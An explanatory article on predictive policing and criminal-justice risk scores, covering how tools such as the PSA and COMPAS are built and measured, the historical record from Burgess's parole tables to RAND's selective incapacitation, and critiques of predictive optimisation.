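# Why predictive policing and recidivism risk scores have fallen short of their promise

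## What crime prediction tools do and how they are judged

Predictive policing means using statistical forecasts of crime to decide where police go or whom they watch. Courts, parole boards and probation services use risk scores, which are numbers or categories for how likely a person is to reoffend or miss a court date. Police forces and courts adopted these tools hoping that statistics would be more accurate, cheaper and fairer than an officer's hunch or a judge's impression. Most independent tests since then have found small benefits or none. Some researchers think such predictions cannot do what their users want, while others think the predictions are decent but institutions fail to make good use of them. They disagree partly because people mean quite different things when they say a tool "works".

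### Three kinds of tool

Place-based prediction forecasts where and when crime is likely. It builds on criminologists' long-standing observation that crime clusters in a small number of places. Andrew Ferguson, a law professor at American University, described the main early designs at a workshop whose proceedings the National Academies published as *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2025). One design, drawn from seismology, treats some property crimes like earthquakes that set off aftershocks. Similar crimes follow nearby and soon after, either because the same group comes back or because the spot stays vulnerable. PredPol, the best-known product, used this idea to map boxes about 500 feet on a side for officers to patrol. Other software combined crime records with the season, the day of the week, holidays and sporting events, and divided the map into coloured zones.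 In risk terrain modelling, analysts instead map physical features such as bus stops, liquor stores and vacant buildings, and can flag a spot before anyone has recorded a crime there.

Person-based prediction forecasts who is likely to commit or suffer crime. The premise is that a small share of people account for much of the serious violence. The standard example is Chicago's Strategic Subject List, which scored residents from 0 to 500 on their chance of being the shooter or the victim in a shooting. The output is a list of names, and police may warn the people on it, offer them help or watch them more closely.

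Risk scores cover people who have already been arrested or convicted. Judges may see the scores when setting bail or passing sentence, parole boards when considering release, and probation offices when deciding how closely to supervise someone. Officials have to make these decisions with or without a score. A watchlist, by contrast, can bring police attention to someone who would otherwise have had none.

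The promises varied with the tool. According to Ferguson, place-based software was introduced around 2009 as "an objective, data-driven policing method" that would help departments manage resources and officers and answer complaints about racial justice. Jim Bueermann, a former police chief, told the same workshop that forecasts of places or people could hold down costs, ease a shortage of recruits and raise public trust. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, reviewed the field in July 2026 and said both kinds appealed because people hoped an algorithm would find patterns that human analysts miss. Lists of people were also meant to reduce violence by helping police reach likely shooters and victims before a shooting.

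The central promise of risk scores was to reduce detention without making the public less safe. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation (2016), in *Public Safety Assessment*, complained that low-risk defendants sat in jail because they could not afford bail, while high-risk defendants often went free. It argued that a risk-based system would detain the few who needed to be held and send home "the significant majority of individuals who can be safely released". Northpointe (2012), in its *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS*, a manual for users of its own commercial tool, cited research that found "objective statistical assessments" to be "superior to human judgment". Similar claims circulated in Europe. Dutch probation services require their staff to use risk algorithms when advising courts, partly to guard against unconscious bias. The Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security (2026), in *Risicovol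 algoritmegebruik* ("risky use of algorithms"), found an internal podcast that likened a probation officer's judgement without the algorithm to tossing a coin.

Police and court products had diverged by 2026. Standalone predictive policing has largely receded. The R Street Institute reported that Santa Cruz, California, PredPol's home town, banned the practice in 2020, and that SoundThinking has taken over the clients of PredPol's successor and now sells prediction as part of a wider suite. Several speakers at the National Academies workshop said that people no longer use the term "predictive policing" much, though Ferguson added that predictive analytics are now common in everyday police systems. The activity also continues under its old name. In September 2026 Techdirt, in its *predictive policing* coverage, relayed a finding by 404 Media that the US Border Patrol runs predictive units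 that analyse Americans' financial activity and pass the results to local police, who then pull drivers over.

Risk scores are still spreading. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, which promotes the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), lists on its page *Implementing the PSA* four whole states and nearly 150 counties and cities that have adopted the tool, including three that did so in 2026. An undated survey, *Where are PRAI being used*, looked at several common national pretrial tools and found them in use in 11 states and 178 further counties.

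### How a risk score is built

Crime prediction tools are all built in much the same way. A developer collects past cases with known outcomes, looks for recorded facts that correlate with the outcome, and gives each fact a weight. The tool adds up the weights for each new person, and the developer divides the range of totals into categories. The PSA is the easiest tool to follow because its whole formula is public.

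The Laura and John Arnold Foundation assembled 1.5 million cases from about 300 American jurisdictions, and its researchers picked the nine factors that best predicted three outcomes: missing a court hearing, a new arrest before trial and a new arrest for violence. The factors cover age, the current charge and the person's record, but not race, ethnicity or geography. The developers set the weights using logistic regression, which estimates how much each factor multiplies the odds of the outcome, and then rounded those multipliers to make scoring easier (Stanford Law School, 2019), so a clerk can calculate a score on paper.

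Take a man of 21, arrested for a non-violent offence while another charge is pending. He has one earlier misdemeanour conviction, has never been sentenced to jail, and missed one hearing last year. The points that Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research (2020), in *Public Safety Assessment*, published give him these scores:

| Factor | Missing court | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
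| Aged 22 or younger | – | 2 | – |
| Charge already pending | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Earlier misdemeanour conviction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One missed hearing in the past two years | 2 | 1 | – |
| Total points | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Final score | 4 out of 6 | 5 out of 6 | no violence flag |

If the police had arrested him after his twenty-third birthday, with the same record, his new-arrest score would have been 4. Each jurisdiction has to write its own table that matches scores to conditions of release, so a 5 can lead to different conditions in different counties. The tool's promoters stress in *How the PSA Works* that it "does not replace judicial discretion".

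COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is older, longer and partly secret. Northpointe, a private company that now trades as Equivant, first developed it in 1998 and sells it for use at many stages, from pretrial release to parole. Some of its data come from a much narrower base than the PSA's. The scale for pretrial release grew out of 2,831 felony defendants in a single county in Michigan, according to Stanford Law School's *COMPAS PRRS II Factsheet* (2019). For the risk of violent reoffending, Northpointe gave a formula of this shape, where each *w* is a separate weight:

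risk = − *w*₁ × age − *w*₂ × age at first arrest + *w*₃ × history of violence + *w*₄ × vocational and educational problems + *w*₅ × history of non-compliance

Northpointe published the form of its violence risk formula but not the weights. Age evidently counts heavily. In the company's own example, a 51-year-old man who was first arrested at 33 has a history of violence that puts him in the top tenth of offenders, yet his risk score is only 3 out of 10. If he were 25 and first arrested at 16, his score would be 8.

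That final score is a decile, a rank from 1 to 10 against a reference group of other offenders. Northpointe treats 1 to 4 as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. Because the score is a rank rather than a probability, Northpointe warned its users that a low decile need not mean a low risk if the reference group is very violent.

Outsiders have had trouble checking how COMPAS calculates its risk scores. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, described a questionnaire yielding 137 variables, though Northpointe's guide lists only 25 items behind the general reoffending score and 28 behind the violent one. They tried to reconstruct the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and found that risk fell with age along a bent line, whereas the documentation implies a straight one. They argued that this invalidated the well-known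 finding of racial bias in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, which had assumed a straight line. They could not confirm their reconstruction, because only Northpointe can check it.

In *Man and Machine*, a review of the research on courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) concluded that most risk tools in use are classical statistical models of the kind insurers have long used. They found only one real-world case of modern machine learning in the field, at the Pennsylvania parole board.

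### Measuring accuracy on 1,000 people

New York State offers real numbers to work with. Lansing (2012), in *New York State COMPAS-Probation Risk and Need Assessment Study*, followed 16,303 people who began probation in 2009 outside New York City and counted those whom police arrested again within two years. Arrest here is a proxy, a recorded outcome that stands in for the reoffending that probation officers care about. Scaled down to 1,000 people, her results look like this (rounding pushes some columns over by one):

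| COMPAS category | People | Arrested again | Not arrested again | Share arrested again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 372 | 63 | 309 | 17% |
| Medium | 290 | 95 | 195 | 33% |
| High | 339 | 182 | 157 | 54% |
| All | 1,000 | 340 | 660 | 34% |

The bottom right figure, 34%, is the base rate, which is the share of the whole group to whom the event happens. The 54% above it is the positive predictive value, which is the share of people flagged as high risk to whom the event then happens. Of the 340 people whom police arrested again, 158 were not flagged because they were in the low and medium groups.

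Accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct, is a poor guide here. If "high" counts as a prediction of arrest and everything else as a prediction of no arrest, the scale is right about 685 of the 1,000 people. Predicting that nobody would be arrested again would be right about 660. When the base rate is lower, predicting no arrests is even more accurate, which is why Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call accuracy a coarse and often misleading measure.

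The result also depends on where the office draws the line. If it flags the medium group too, it catches 277 of the 340, about four in five. But it also flags 352 of the 660 who were not arrested, up from 157, and the positive predictive value drops to 44%. No statistic can settle which line is better, because that depends on how bad it is to watch or detain someone needlessly compared with missing someone who reoffends.

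Researchers usually report the AUC (area under the curve), which doesn't require choosing a cutoff. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person from the 340 has a higher score than a randomly chosen person from the 660, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. Lansing found an AUC of 0.71 for COMPAS, which means it ranks about 159,000 of the 224,400 possible pairs among these 1,000 people correctly. Labels for AUC values deserve little weight, since 0.71 is "satisfactory" on Lansing's scheme but "moderate to strong" on Northpointe's own.

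An AUC measures only how well a tool ranks people by risk, so a tool with a high AUC could still overstate everybody's risk by half. Calibration is the agreement between predicted and actual rates. If a tool is well calibrated, 20% of the people given a 20% risk reoffend. Lansing reported good calibration for COMPAS, with arrest rates climbing steadily from 9.1% in the lowest decile to 64.1% in the highest, close to the expected rates. But COMPAS deciles come without percentages, so she obtained the expected rates by fitting a curve to the outcomes of the same people. A curve will usually lie near the points it was fitted to, so a harder test would fix the percentages on one year's cases and check them on the next year's. Calibration was also worse for some groups. The scale somewhat understated the risk of 16- to 18-year-olds and substantially overstated it for people from their mid-forties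 on. It also overstated the risk of some people with traffic convictions, mostly for drink-driving, who made up about 28% of the sample.

The base rate matters most when a tool is used to predict a rarer event. If only 100 of the 1,000 people were arrested again, and the scale still flagged 54% of those arrested and 24% of the rest, it would flag about 54 of the 100 and 214 of the 900. The AUC would stay the same, but the positive predictive value would fall from 54% to 20%, meaning that four in five flags would be wrong.

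### Four meanings of success

Lansing called the New York scale "effective" after applying four statistical criteria, all of them about how scores were distributed and how they lined up with later arrests. A county official who reads that word might reasonably think that the scale had reduced reoffending, or at least improved on what probation officers did before. The study tested neither. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi separate three questions that research on risk scores tends to blur: how well the tool predicts, how it compares with a human, and what happens when a human uses it. The last of these is really two questions, because a tool can change what judges do without making anyone better off. That leaves four claims that someone might be making in saying that a tool works:

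1. The forecast is accurate.
2. It beats the method it replaced.
3. It changes decisions.
4. The changed decisions improve outcomes, such as less crime or less detention.

The New York figures are evidence only for the first claim. To test the second, Lansing would have needed the probation officers' own forecasts for the same people, made without the scale. It is not obvious in advance which forecasts would be more accurate. In Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's notation, the tool computes *f*(*X*), a function of recorded facts *X* such as age and past convictions. The judge forms *g*(*X*, *U*, *ε*), where *U* is useful knowledge missing from the record, such as signs of remorse, and *ε* is noise, such as fatigue or a defendant's manner. A tool that knows less than the judge can still predict better if noise worsens the judge's predictions more than the extra knowledge improves them.

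The New York study offers some evidence on the third claim, since only 1% of cases involved an override of the recommended level of supervision. This suggests that the scale influenced officers, but if they would have chosen the same levels without it, it had no effect. Judges have further reasons to depart from a score. A sentence may also serve to punish or deter, so a judge can fully accept a forecast and still decide against it.

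Testing the fourth claim requires comparing similar people or places with and without the tool, ideally assigned at random, and few studies do this. Youngsub Lee of University College London told the National Academies workshop that he and his colleagues had found 161 studies of place-based prediction, 155 of which only tested forecasts against past data. Jerry Ratcliffe, a criminologist at Temple University, said there that the right comparison is with what police already do, since a sergeant who sends extra officers to a rough corner is also making a prediction.

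In policing, the first and fourth claims can conflict. If a patrol car in a flagged box scares off a burglar, the police have prevented a crime, but the forecast is recorded as a false alarm.

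## Crime prediction before machine learning

The Illinois parole board started using risk scores in 1933, and by 1935 a researcher had found signs that such scores could quickly go wrong. Similar problems arose twice more in the next fifty years. Psychiatrists in New York held patients they considered dangerous, most of whom turned out not to need secure custody. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, projected a fall in robbery that proved smaller when others redid the calculations.

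### Burgess's parole tables

In the 1920s Illinois prisoners served open-ended sentences, and a parole board decided when to release each man. In 1928 Ernest Burgess, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, published a study of 3,000 men paroled from three of the state's prisons. *Parole Prediction* (Schuessler, 1955) describes Burgess's method. He used 21 factors, such as type of offence, number of associates and nationality. For each factor he sorted the men into classes and calculated what share of each class had violated parole. A man earned one point for each of his classes that had a lower violation rate than the whole group. Every factor counted equally, and a higher score meant a lower predicted risk of violating parole.

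This is Burgess's table for 1,000 men from the prison at Joliet. Violations include minor ones, and the numbers of violators are calculated from his percentages.

| Points | Men | Violators | Share who violated parole |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16–21 | 68 | 1 | 1.5% |
| 14–15 | 140 | 3 | 2.2% |
| 13 | 91 | 8 | 8.8% |
| 12 | 106 | 16 | 15.1% |
| 11 | 110 | 25 | 22.7% |
| 10 | 88 | 30 | 34.1% |
| 7–9 | 287 | 126 | 43.9% |
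| 5–6 | 85 | 57 | 67.1% |
| 2–4 | 25 | 19 | 76.0% |
| All | 1,000 | 285 | 28.5% |

The scores ranked these men well. The table implies an AUC of about 0.79, higher than the 0.71 that Lansing found for COMPAS in New York about eighty years later. But Burgess tested the scores on the same men whose records he had used to assign the points, which makes any tool look more accurate than it would on new cases.

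Even with this ranking, only the bottom two groups, 110 men in all, had violation rates above one half. If the board had forecast violation for those 110 and success for everyone else, it would have been wrong about 243 of the 1,000 men, compared with 285 if it had forecast success for everyone. The table therefore cut errors by about 15%. In 1949, Lloyd Ohlin and Otis Dudley Duncan made the same comparison for 22 published tables and found an average cut of 16%, according to Schuessler. This comparison slightly understates the tables' value, because a board choosing whom to release also benefits from knowing that one man's chance of violating is 2% and another's is 67%.

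Burgess hoped prediction would help rescue parole, which Chicago's newspapers were attacking in editorials with titles like "Reform Parole or Abolish it". In *Protecting the Public by Parole and by Parole Prediction*, Burgess (1936) told prison officials that the method, used cautiously, would help protect the public from habitual and professional criminals. By then three Illinois institutions had prediction tables, each with nine to 18 risk groups. Whenever a man came up for parole, the sociologist and actuary gave the board a statement of his statistical chances.

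Some of the factors look strange now, such as the "social types" hobo and ne'er-do-well, which Stevenson and Cox (2026) list in *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice* along with mental age and race or nationality. They trace the tool to eugenic criminology, the belief that crime comes mostly from people with inborn defects. Burgess belonged to the American Eugenics Society, though most of his research dealt with social causes. Stevenson and Cox accept that such origins do not automatically condemn today's tools. Their more practical point is that every factor except the prisoner's punishment record was fixed by the time of sentencing, so the score could hardly reflect whether he had reformed, which was supposed to be the board's main concern.

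The tables also became less accurate over time. Barkev Sanders built one from 5,683 federal prisoners paroled in the year to June 1934, then used it to score 2,838 men paroled in the following six months. Violation rates rose steadily from one score group to the next in the original sample, but varied erratically in the second. In Illinois, Michael Hakeem checked the state's 1938 table against 1,108 men paroled in 1939 and 1940. They violated parole less often than the table predicted at every level of risk, by about 13% on average. Ohlin found the same problem among 8,013 parolees. Because the number of men who fail in their first year bears a steady relation to the number who fail over five, he could use each year's early failures to update the whole table. This made the predicted rates reasonably accurate again, but did not guarantee fewer errors than predicting the same outcome for everyone.

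### The Baxstrom patients

Burgess could study only men whom the parole board had released, so nobody knew how the men it kept in prison would have behaved. This is the selective labels problem. It makes mistaken forecasts of danger hard to detect, because a person who stays locked up has little chance to prove the forecast wrong. A 1966 US Supreme Court ruling gave researchers a rare way around this problem.

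Johnnie Baxstrom went to prison in New York in 1959 for assault. According to Hicks, a prison physician certified him as insane two years later, and the state moved him to Dannemora, a psychiatric hospital for prisoners. When his sentence was about to end, New York kept him there on the opinion of two hospital doctors, after a hearing at which he appeared alone. The Supreme Court ruled in *Baxstrom v. Herold* that this procedure denied him equal protection of the law. The ruling covered everyone the state was holding on the same basis, so between March and August 1966 New York moved nearly 1,000 patients from its two hospitals for the "criminally insane" to ordinary civil hospitals. Doctors could not hold back the patients who worried them most. The judgement that such patients need a secure hospital normally goes untested, but the forced transfer tested it, although without a comparison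 group.

Most of the Baxstrom patients were evidently not too dangerous for civil hospitals. *Operation Baxstrom After One Year* counted 969 transfers and reported no significant problems. Civil hospitals had released more than 200 of the patients, and officials had certified only seven as too dangerous to stay. *The Community Adjustment and Criminal Activity of the Baxstrom Patients* (1972) followed the group for four years. At the end of that period, about half were in civil hospitals, 27% were living in the community and 14% had died. Only 3% were in a prison or a hospital for the criminally insane.

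There was also no obvious way to pick out the exceptions in advance. *Follow-Up on Baxstrom Patients Returned to Hospitals for the Criminally Insane* compared the 26 patients who went back to secure hospitals with the rest of the 967. The 26 tended to be younger and to have more serious criminal records, but no factor or set of factors separated them significantly from the others. With only 26 cases, though, a study could miss all but large differences.

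Steadman and Cocozza (1974) gave their verdict in the subtitle of *Careers of the Criminally Insane*, "excessive social control of deviance". The figures support that verdict for secure hospitals. They are weaker evidence of how the patients would have behaved if freed, since about half were still under hospital supervision after four years, and the number of deaths suggests that many were old or ill. Counting returns to secure custody would also miss any violence that civil hospitals handled on their own wards.

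### Monahan's estimate and his later view

The best-known summary of the evidence on clinical forecasts, psychologist John Monahan's *Clinical Prediction of Violent Behavior* (1981), found that when psychiatrists and psychologists predicted violence, they were wrong about two times out of three. In a 1982 brief to the Supreme Court, quoted in Prison Legal News' *Psychiatry Can't Predict Violent Behavior*, the American Psychiatric Association said that long-term predictions of dangerousness were wrong "in at least two out of three cases". In 1983 the Court nonetheless allowed psychiatrists to give such predictions in a death penalty case, *Barefoot v. Estelle*, over a dissent that relied on Monahan's figure.

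Predictions of violence that are wrong two times out of three can still be better than a coin toss, because violence is uncommon. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients will become violent, and that a clinician flags 70 of them along with 140 of the other 900. Two thirds of the 210 flags are wrong, but one in three of the flagged patients becomes violent, compared with about one in 26 of the others. The flags are therefore useful for judging risk, although confining everyone flagged would mean confining two harmless people for each violent one.

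Monahan wrote the 1981 book to help clinicians predict violence better, and in it he listed the factors most closely tied to violence, including past violence, age, sex and the abuse of alcohol or opiates. He later put more faith in statistical instruments. According to Crime Library's *Predicting Extreme Fatal Violence*, Monahan and his colleagues wanted researchers to measure risk factors separately, use representative samples and state the potential for harm only as a probability. He thought a large MacArthur Foundation study of mental disorder and violence had met these conditions, though critics disputed that its sample was representative.

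Some of the improvement comes from a change in what counts as an error. A clinician who calls a patient dangerous is wrong if the patient never becomes violent. An instrument that gives the same patient a one-in-three chance of violence is not wrong in that case, as long as about a third of the patients with that score do become violent. A court still has to decide whether a one-in-three chance justifies confinement.

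### Greenwood's plan for selective incapacitation

While psychiatrists were losing confidence in long-term predictions, Peter Greenwood at RAND was proposing to base prison terms on them. He and his colleagues had surveyed about 2,200 inmates in California, Michigan and Texas about the crimes they had committed before their arrest. Half of the active robbers reported fewer than five robberies a year, while a tenth reported more than 87. Greenwood and Abrahamse (1982) argued in *Selective Incapacitation* that a state could therefore prevent more crime with the same number of cells by imprisoning the most active offenders for longer and the others for less time.

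Their calculation started from a standard model. Let λ be the number of crimes an offender commits per year while free, *q* the chance that a crime leads to arrest and conviction, *J* the chance that a conviction leads to jail or prison, and *S* the average number of years served. The crime that remains, as a share of what offenders would commit if nobody ever locked them up, is

1 / (1 + λ*qJS*)

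If an offender commits ten crimes a year, with a 3% chance of conviction for each, a 50% chance of incarceration if convicted and two years served, λ*qJS* is 0.3. Crime is then 1/1.3, or 77%, of what it would be without incarceration, so incarceration prevents 23%. In this model, a year in prison prevents as many crimes as the prisoner would have committed in that year, whether ten or 100. Using prison space to prevent the most crime therefore requires identifying the offenders with the highest crime rates.

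To tell them apart, Greenwood used a Burgess-style count, with one point for each of seven facts:

- a previous conviction for the same type of crime
- more than half of the past two years spent behind bars
- a conviction before the age of 16
- time in a state or federal juvenile institution
- heroin or barbiturate use in the past two years
- heroin or barbiturate use as a juvenile
- work for less than half of the past two years

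A score of 0 or 1 predicted a low rate of offending, 2 or 3 a medium rate, and 4 or more a high rate. Among convicted robbers in California, the three groups reported an average of 2.2, 11.0 and 30.9 robberies a year. Greenwood and Abrahamse estimated that selective sentencing could cut robbery in California by 15% while the state held 5% fewer robbers. Lengthening every robber's term equally would have required holding 25% more robbers to achieve the same cut. They estimated that the most selective version, in which predicted high-rate robbers served about eight years and all others served one year in jail, could cut robbery by 20% with no extra prisoners.

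Greenwood and Abrahamse warned that their data were self-reported and said others should repeat the work elsewhere. They estimated that cutting robbery by 10% in Texas would take 30% more incarceration. Legislators in some states introduced bills based on selective incapacitation anyway. Von Hirsch and Gottfredson (1984), in *Selective Incapacitation: Some Queries about Research Design and Equity*, objected that it was a "strikingly repackaged" version of the old practice of sentencing people based on predictions.

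Visher (1986), in *The Rand Inmate Survey*, reanalyzed the inmates' original answers and confirmed that a few offenders report a very large number of crimes. But only 45% of the inmates that RAND's scale placed in the high-rate group belonged there. In Michigan, at least a quarter of the robbers in that group reported no robberies. RAND also had criminal records only for prison inmates, so everyone in a local jail scored zero for previous convictions, and that factor partly measured whether a judge had sent the man to prison.

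The promised fall in robbery proved fragile too. Jacqueline Cohen had already put RAND's published numbers back through the model and got 13% instead of 20%. Visher's paper shows how the estimate moved as the assumptions changed:

| Estimate for the most selective policy | Robberies | Robbers held |
|---|---|---|
| California, as RAND reported it | down 20% | no change |
| California, Cohen's recalculation | down 13% | down 8% |
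| California, Visher's own estimates of crime rates | down 13% | almost no change |
| California, allowing for offenders who would have stopped anyway | down 5–10% | – |
| California, with a stricter cutoff for "high-rate" | up 6% | down 20% |
| Michigan | up 33% | down nearly 50% |

The increases came from earlier releases. Robbers in Michigan were already serving five years on average, and the policy would have released most of them after one. The stricter cutoff had a similar effect in California, where Greenwood's original cutoff had put 43% of incarcerated robbers in a "high-rate" group that he had meant to cover the top quarter.

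Greenwood and Turner (1987) then tested the scale against later arrests in *Selective Incapacitation Revisited*, following about 200 of the surveyed California prisoners for two years after release. The scale achieved 24% of the possible improvement over chance, compared with 39% when it was tested against the men's own accounts of their past crimes. Predicted high-rate offenders averaged 1.1 arrests a year and the others 0.8, a much smaller gap than in their reported crimes.

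Greenwood and Turner could not tell why. The predicted high-rate men may have been better at avoiding arrest, or they may have exaggerated how many crimes they committed. Their own accounts imply that police caught them for only 1–2% of their crimes, compared with 3–4% for the others. A separate survey of inmates in New Orleans arrived at the same seven factors with the same accuracy, but it also relied on what inmates said about themselves, so it could not show which explanation was right.

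### What more data and computing could fix

In all three episodes, officials relied on forecasts, or prepared to, before anyone had checked them on new cases, but the failures differed. Burgess's tables came to overstate everyone's risk as conditions changed. New York's doctors had judged only that a patient belonged in a secure hospital, so there was no explicit forecast to correct. Greenwood's scale was of some use in predicting offending, but he overestimated what a state could achieve by basing sentences on it.

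Computers make several of these faults easy to repair. A parole agency can now update its rates every month, test a tool on cases its designers never saw, and rerun a sentencing model under dozens of assumptions in an afternoon. With larger samples and complete records, Greenwood would have avoided the confusion over jail inmates.

Cleverer formulas seemed less promising. Ohlin found that 12 of Burgess's factors predicted as well as all 21. In 1954 Bernard Kirby used least squares, a standard method for finding the best weights, on 455 federal parolees. His table did slightly better than one with arbitrary weights, and only 10% better than predicting the same outcome for everyone. Schuessler blamed the information in the tables, which did not sharply separate violators from everyone else. Early attempts to use new kinds of information had mixed results. Daniel Glaser got somewhat better predictions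 from seven items on how far a man identified with crime as a way of life, but inmates' hunches about 110 fellow prisoners were slightly less accurate than Burgess's points.

Computing power also cannot show what a detained person would have done if released, or whether a man with few arrests commits few crimes or is just hard to catch. Greenwood and Turner wanted to answer the question about arrests by checking inmates' stories against police reports of particular crimes, and suggested that lie detectors might help.

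## The argument that these predictions fail by design

Some critics object to the practice itself of forecasting what people will do and treating them accordingly, so better data and more testing would not answer their objection. They argue that these systems cannot deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency that developers promise, that a risk score does not show how to lower the risk, and that concentrating police on high-risk groups can raise crime even when the forecasts are right.

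### Seven flaws in predictive optimisation

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) coined the term "predictive optimisation" for the practice it opposes, in which a developer uses machine learning to predict individuals' future outcomes and an institution uses those predictions to make decisions about them. A college does this if it trains a model to forecast each applicant's first-year grades and admits those with the best forecasts. Training a model to copy admissions officers' past choices would not count, because that model doesn't predict a future event. Pretrial scores such as COMPAS meet the definition. PredPol does not, because its forecasts are used to make decisions about places, so the argument does not apply to most place-based prediction.

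The researchers reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages and found 47 possible examples. They chose eight for close study, looking for systems that institutions widely use to make major decisions about people's lives. One was COMPAS, and the others predict child maltreatment, job performance, dropping out of college, loan repayment, suicide, medical need and life insurance risk. The developers commonly claimed their systems were accurate, fair and efficient. According to *AI cannot predict the future. But companies keep trying (and failing)*, a summary of the project, the team then read more than 100 papers on the shortcomings of such systems and selected seven criticisms that challenged those claims.

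Four of the seven undermine accuracy. Developers train models on arrests as a proxy for crime, so a model that predicts arrests well may still predict crime badly. A model that is accurate in one place may also be less accurate in another, because the people courts score there can differ from those it was built on, a problem called distribution shift. Prediction is also limited because some crimes are committed on impulse and no data set records everything that matters in a person's life. Finally, people adapt to being scored. COMPAS asks defendants whether they agree that "A hungry person has a right to steal", and a defendant who wants to be released can guess the better answer. Wang and colleagues treat this as a case of Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

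A tool can be fair by one measure and unfair by another. Suppose a tool scores two groups of 1,000 people. In each group it flags 60% of those who will reoffend, and half of its flags are right. If 400 people in one group will reoffend, the tool flags 240 of them along with 240 others, who make up 40% of the 600 who will not. If only 200 will reoffend in the other group, it flags 120 of them and 120 others, who make up 15% of the 800 who will not. A flag is equally likely to be right in both groups, yet people who will not reoffend are more than twice as likely to be flagged in the first group. No imperfect tool can equalise all of these figures when rates of reoffending differ, so a developer who promises fairness has to choose one meaning of the word over another. Wang and colleagues add that adjusting the model does not address the causes of the difference in rates.

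Letting people challenge mistakes makes these tools less efficient. A defendant would need to see the data and understand how the tool reached its score, and somebody would have to hear the appeal. This takes up staff time that automation was supposed to save. The researchers thought none of the eight systems offered a satisfactory way to contest a decision.

The seventh flaw would remain even if every forecast were correct. Developers optimise a model to predict an outcome, but the best prediction may not lead to the best decision.

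Wang and colleagues checked eight systems for seven flaws. Of the 56 combinations, they report concrete evidence for 22 and partial or circumstantial evidence for the other 34. For COMPAS, they report concrete evidence of every flaw except gaming. They attribute many of the weaker ratings to secretive developers and a shortage of research. But a weaker rating can also rest on their own reasoning or on a study of a similar system, so the results are better evidence that the flaws are widespread than that they do much damage in each case.

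Wang and colleagues conclude that predictive optimisation is "presumptively illegitimate". Until now, campaigners have had to show that each system does harm. The researchers instead want developers and the agencies that use their products to show how they avoid each flaw, and they provide 27 questions to answer before deployment. They argue that developers without satisfactory answers should not go ahead. A travel agency that predicts who might want a holiday has little to justify. The need for justification is greatest when a single body decides, the consequences are severe and the decision imposes a burden, as with pretrial detention.

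### The same flaws in human judgement

The comparison that Wang and colleagues draw is mainly with other kinds of automation. They describe human judgement as noisy, costly and biased, but they do not run a judge through the same seven tests. Doing so suggests that few of the flaws are peculiar to machine learning:

| Flaw | Does a judge working alone share it? | What would show how serious it is |
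|---|---|---|
| Good predictions may not lead to good decisions | Yes, though a judge can ask why someone missed court | Trials of different responses |
| Arrests stand in for crime | Yes, since judges also learn of arrests rather than crimes | Other measures of crime |
| Conditions differ from those in past cases | Yes, but a widely used tool spreads one error across many courts | Local checks of predicted rates |
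| Human behaviour is hard to predict | Yes | Forecasts by judges and tools for the same people |
| Error rates differ between groups | Yes, because the arithmetic applies to any imperfect forecast | Error rates for each group |
| People cannot contest the result | In part: judges can give reasons, but nobody can inspect their weighting | Records of errors and appeals |
| People game the assessment | Yes, since defendants can feign remorse | Checks of answers against records |

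Modern machine learning explains little of this failure, since few risk tools use it. Barabas, Dinakar and colleagues (2017) observed in *Interventions over Predictions* that even the tools that do use it only extend older methods incrementally. Burgess's parole tables had several of the same weaknesses in 1928.

Secrecy and complexity are more distinctive of software, but developers can avoid both, as they did with the Public Safety Assessment. Most of its inputs come from court records that a defendant cannot easily fake. Wang and colleagues accept that simple, interpretable models would help people contest decisions, but they say each such change moves a system slightly away from their definition of predictive optimisation. This keeps their general argument intact, but it also means the argument applies less strongly to the better tools.

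Whether the burden of proof should fall on developers alone is also debatable. Wang and colleagues reason that power always needs justification, but that applies equally to a judge who detains people on instinct. They acknowledge that a flawed system might be legitimate if every alternative did serious harm. They also suggest lotteries for allocating some scarce goods, such as college places, but doubt that lotteries would suit bail. Someone has to decide who goes home before trial, so an agency defending a risk score should have to show that the score improves on judges' unaided decisions. It should not have to prove the score free of all seven flaws, because no judge could meet that standard.

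### Knowing the risk without knowing the remedy

Barabas and colleagues are concerned more with the purpose of risk scores than with their accuracy. They see even a bail decision as an intervention in someone's life, so they think a court should ask which conditions would help that person return for trial.

Take two defendants who each have a 40% chance of missing court if released without help. One loses track of dates, while the other is thinking of leaving the state. The chances of a missed hearing under three decisions might look like this (the numbers are invented):

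| Defendant | Release only | Release with text reminders | Detention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loses track of dates | 40% | 10% | 0% |
| May leave the state | 40% | 39% | 0% |

Both defendants have the same score, so a judge who sees only the score might detain both. A few text messages would remove most of the forgetful man's risk and let him keep his job, but they would barely reduce the other man's risk. Wang and colleagues cite a study by Fishbane and colleagues in which text reminders of court dates reduced missed appearances. A typical tool estimates P(*Y* | *X*), the chance of outcome *Y* for people with recorded facts *X*, given how courts treated such people in the past. The judge, however, needs P(*Y*(*d*) | *X*), where *Y*(*d*) is what would happen under decision *d*.

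Past treatment can also make a score misleading. *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes* (Zezulka and Genin, 2025) discusses a model that gave pneumonia patients with asthma a low risk of death. These patients had done well because doctors sent them straight to intensive care, so a hospital that used the scores to turn away low-risk patients would have put them in danger. A court could make the same mistake if its staff had always telephoned defendants with poor attendance records. Those defendants would look reliable in the data, and the court might stop the calls that had been getting them to court.

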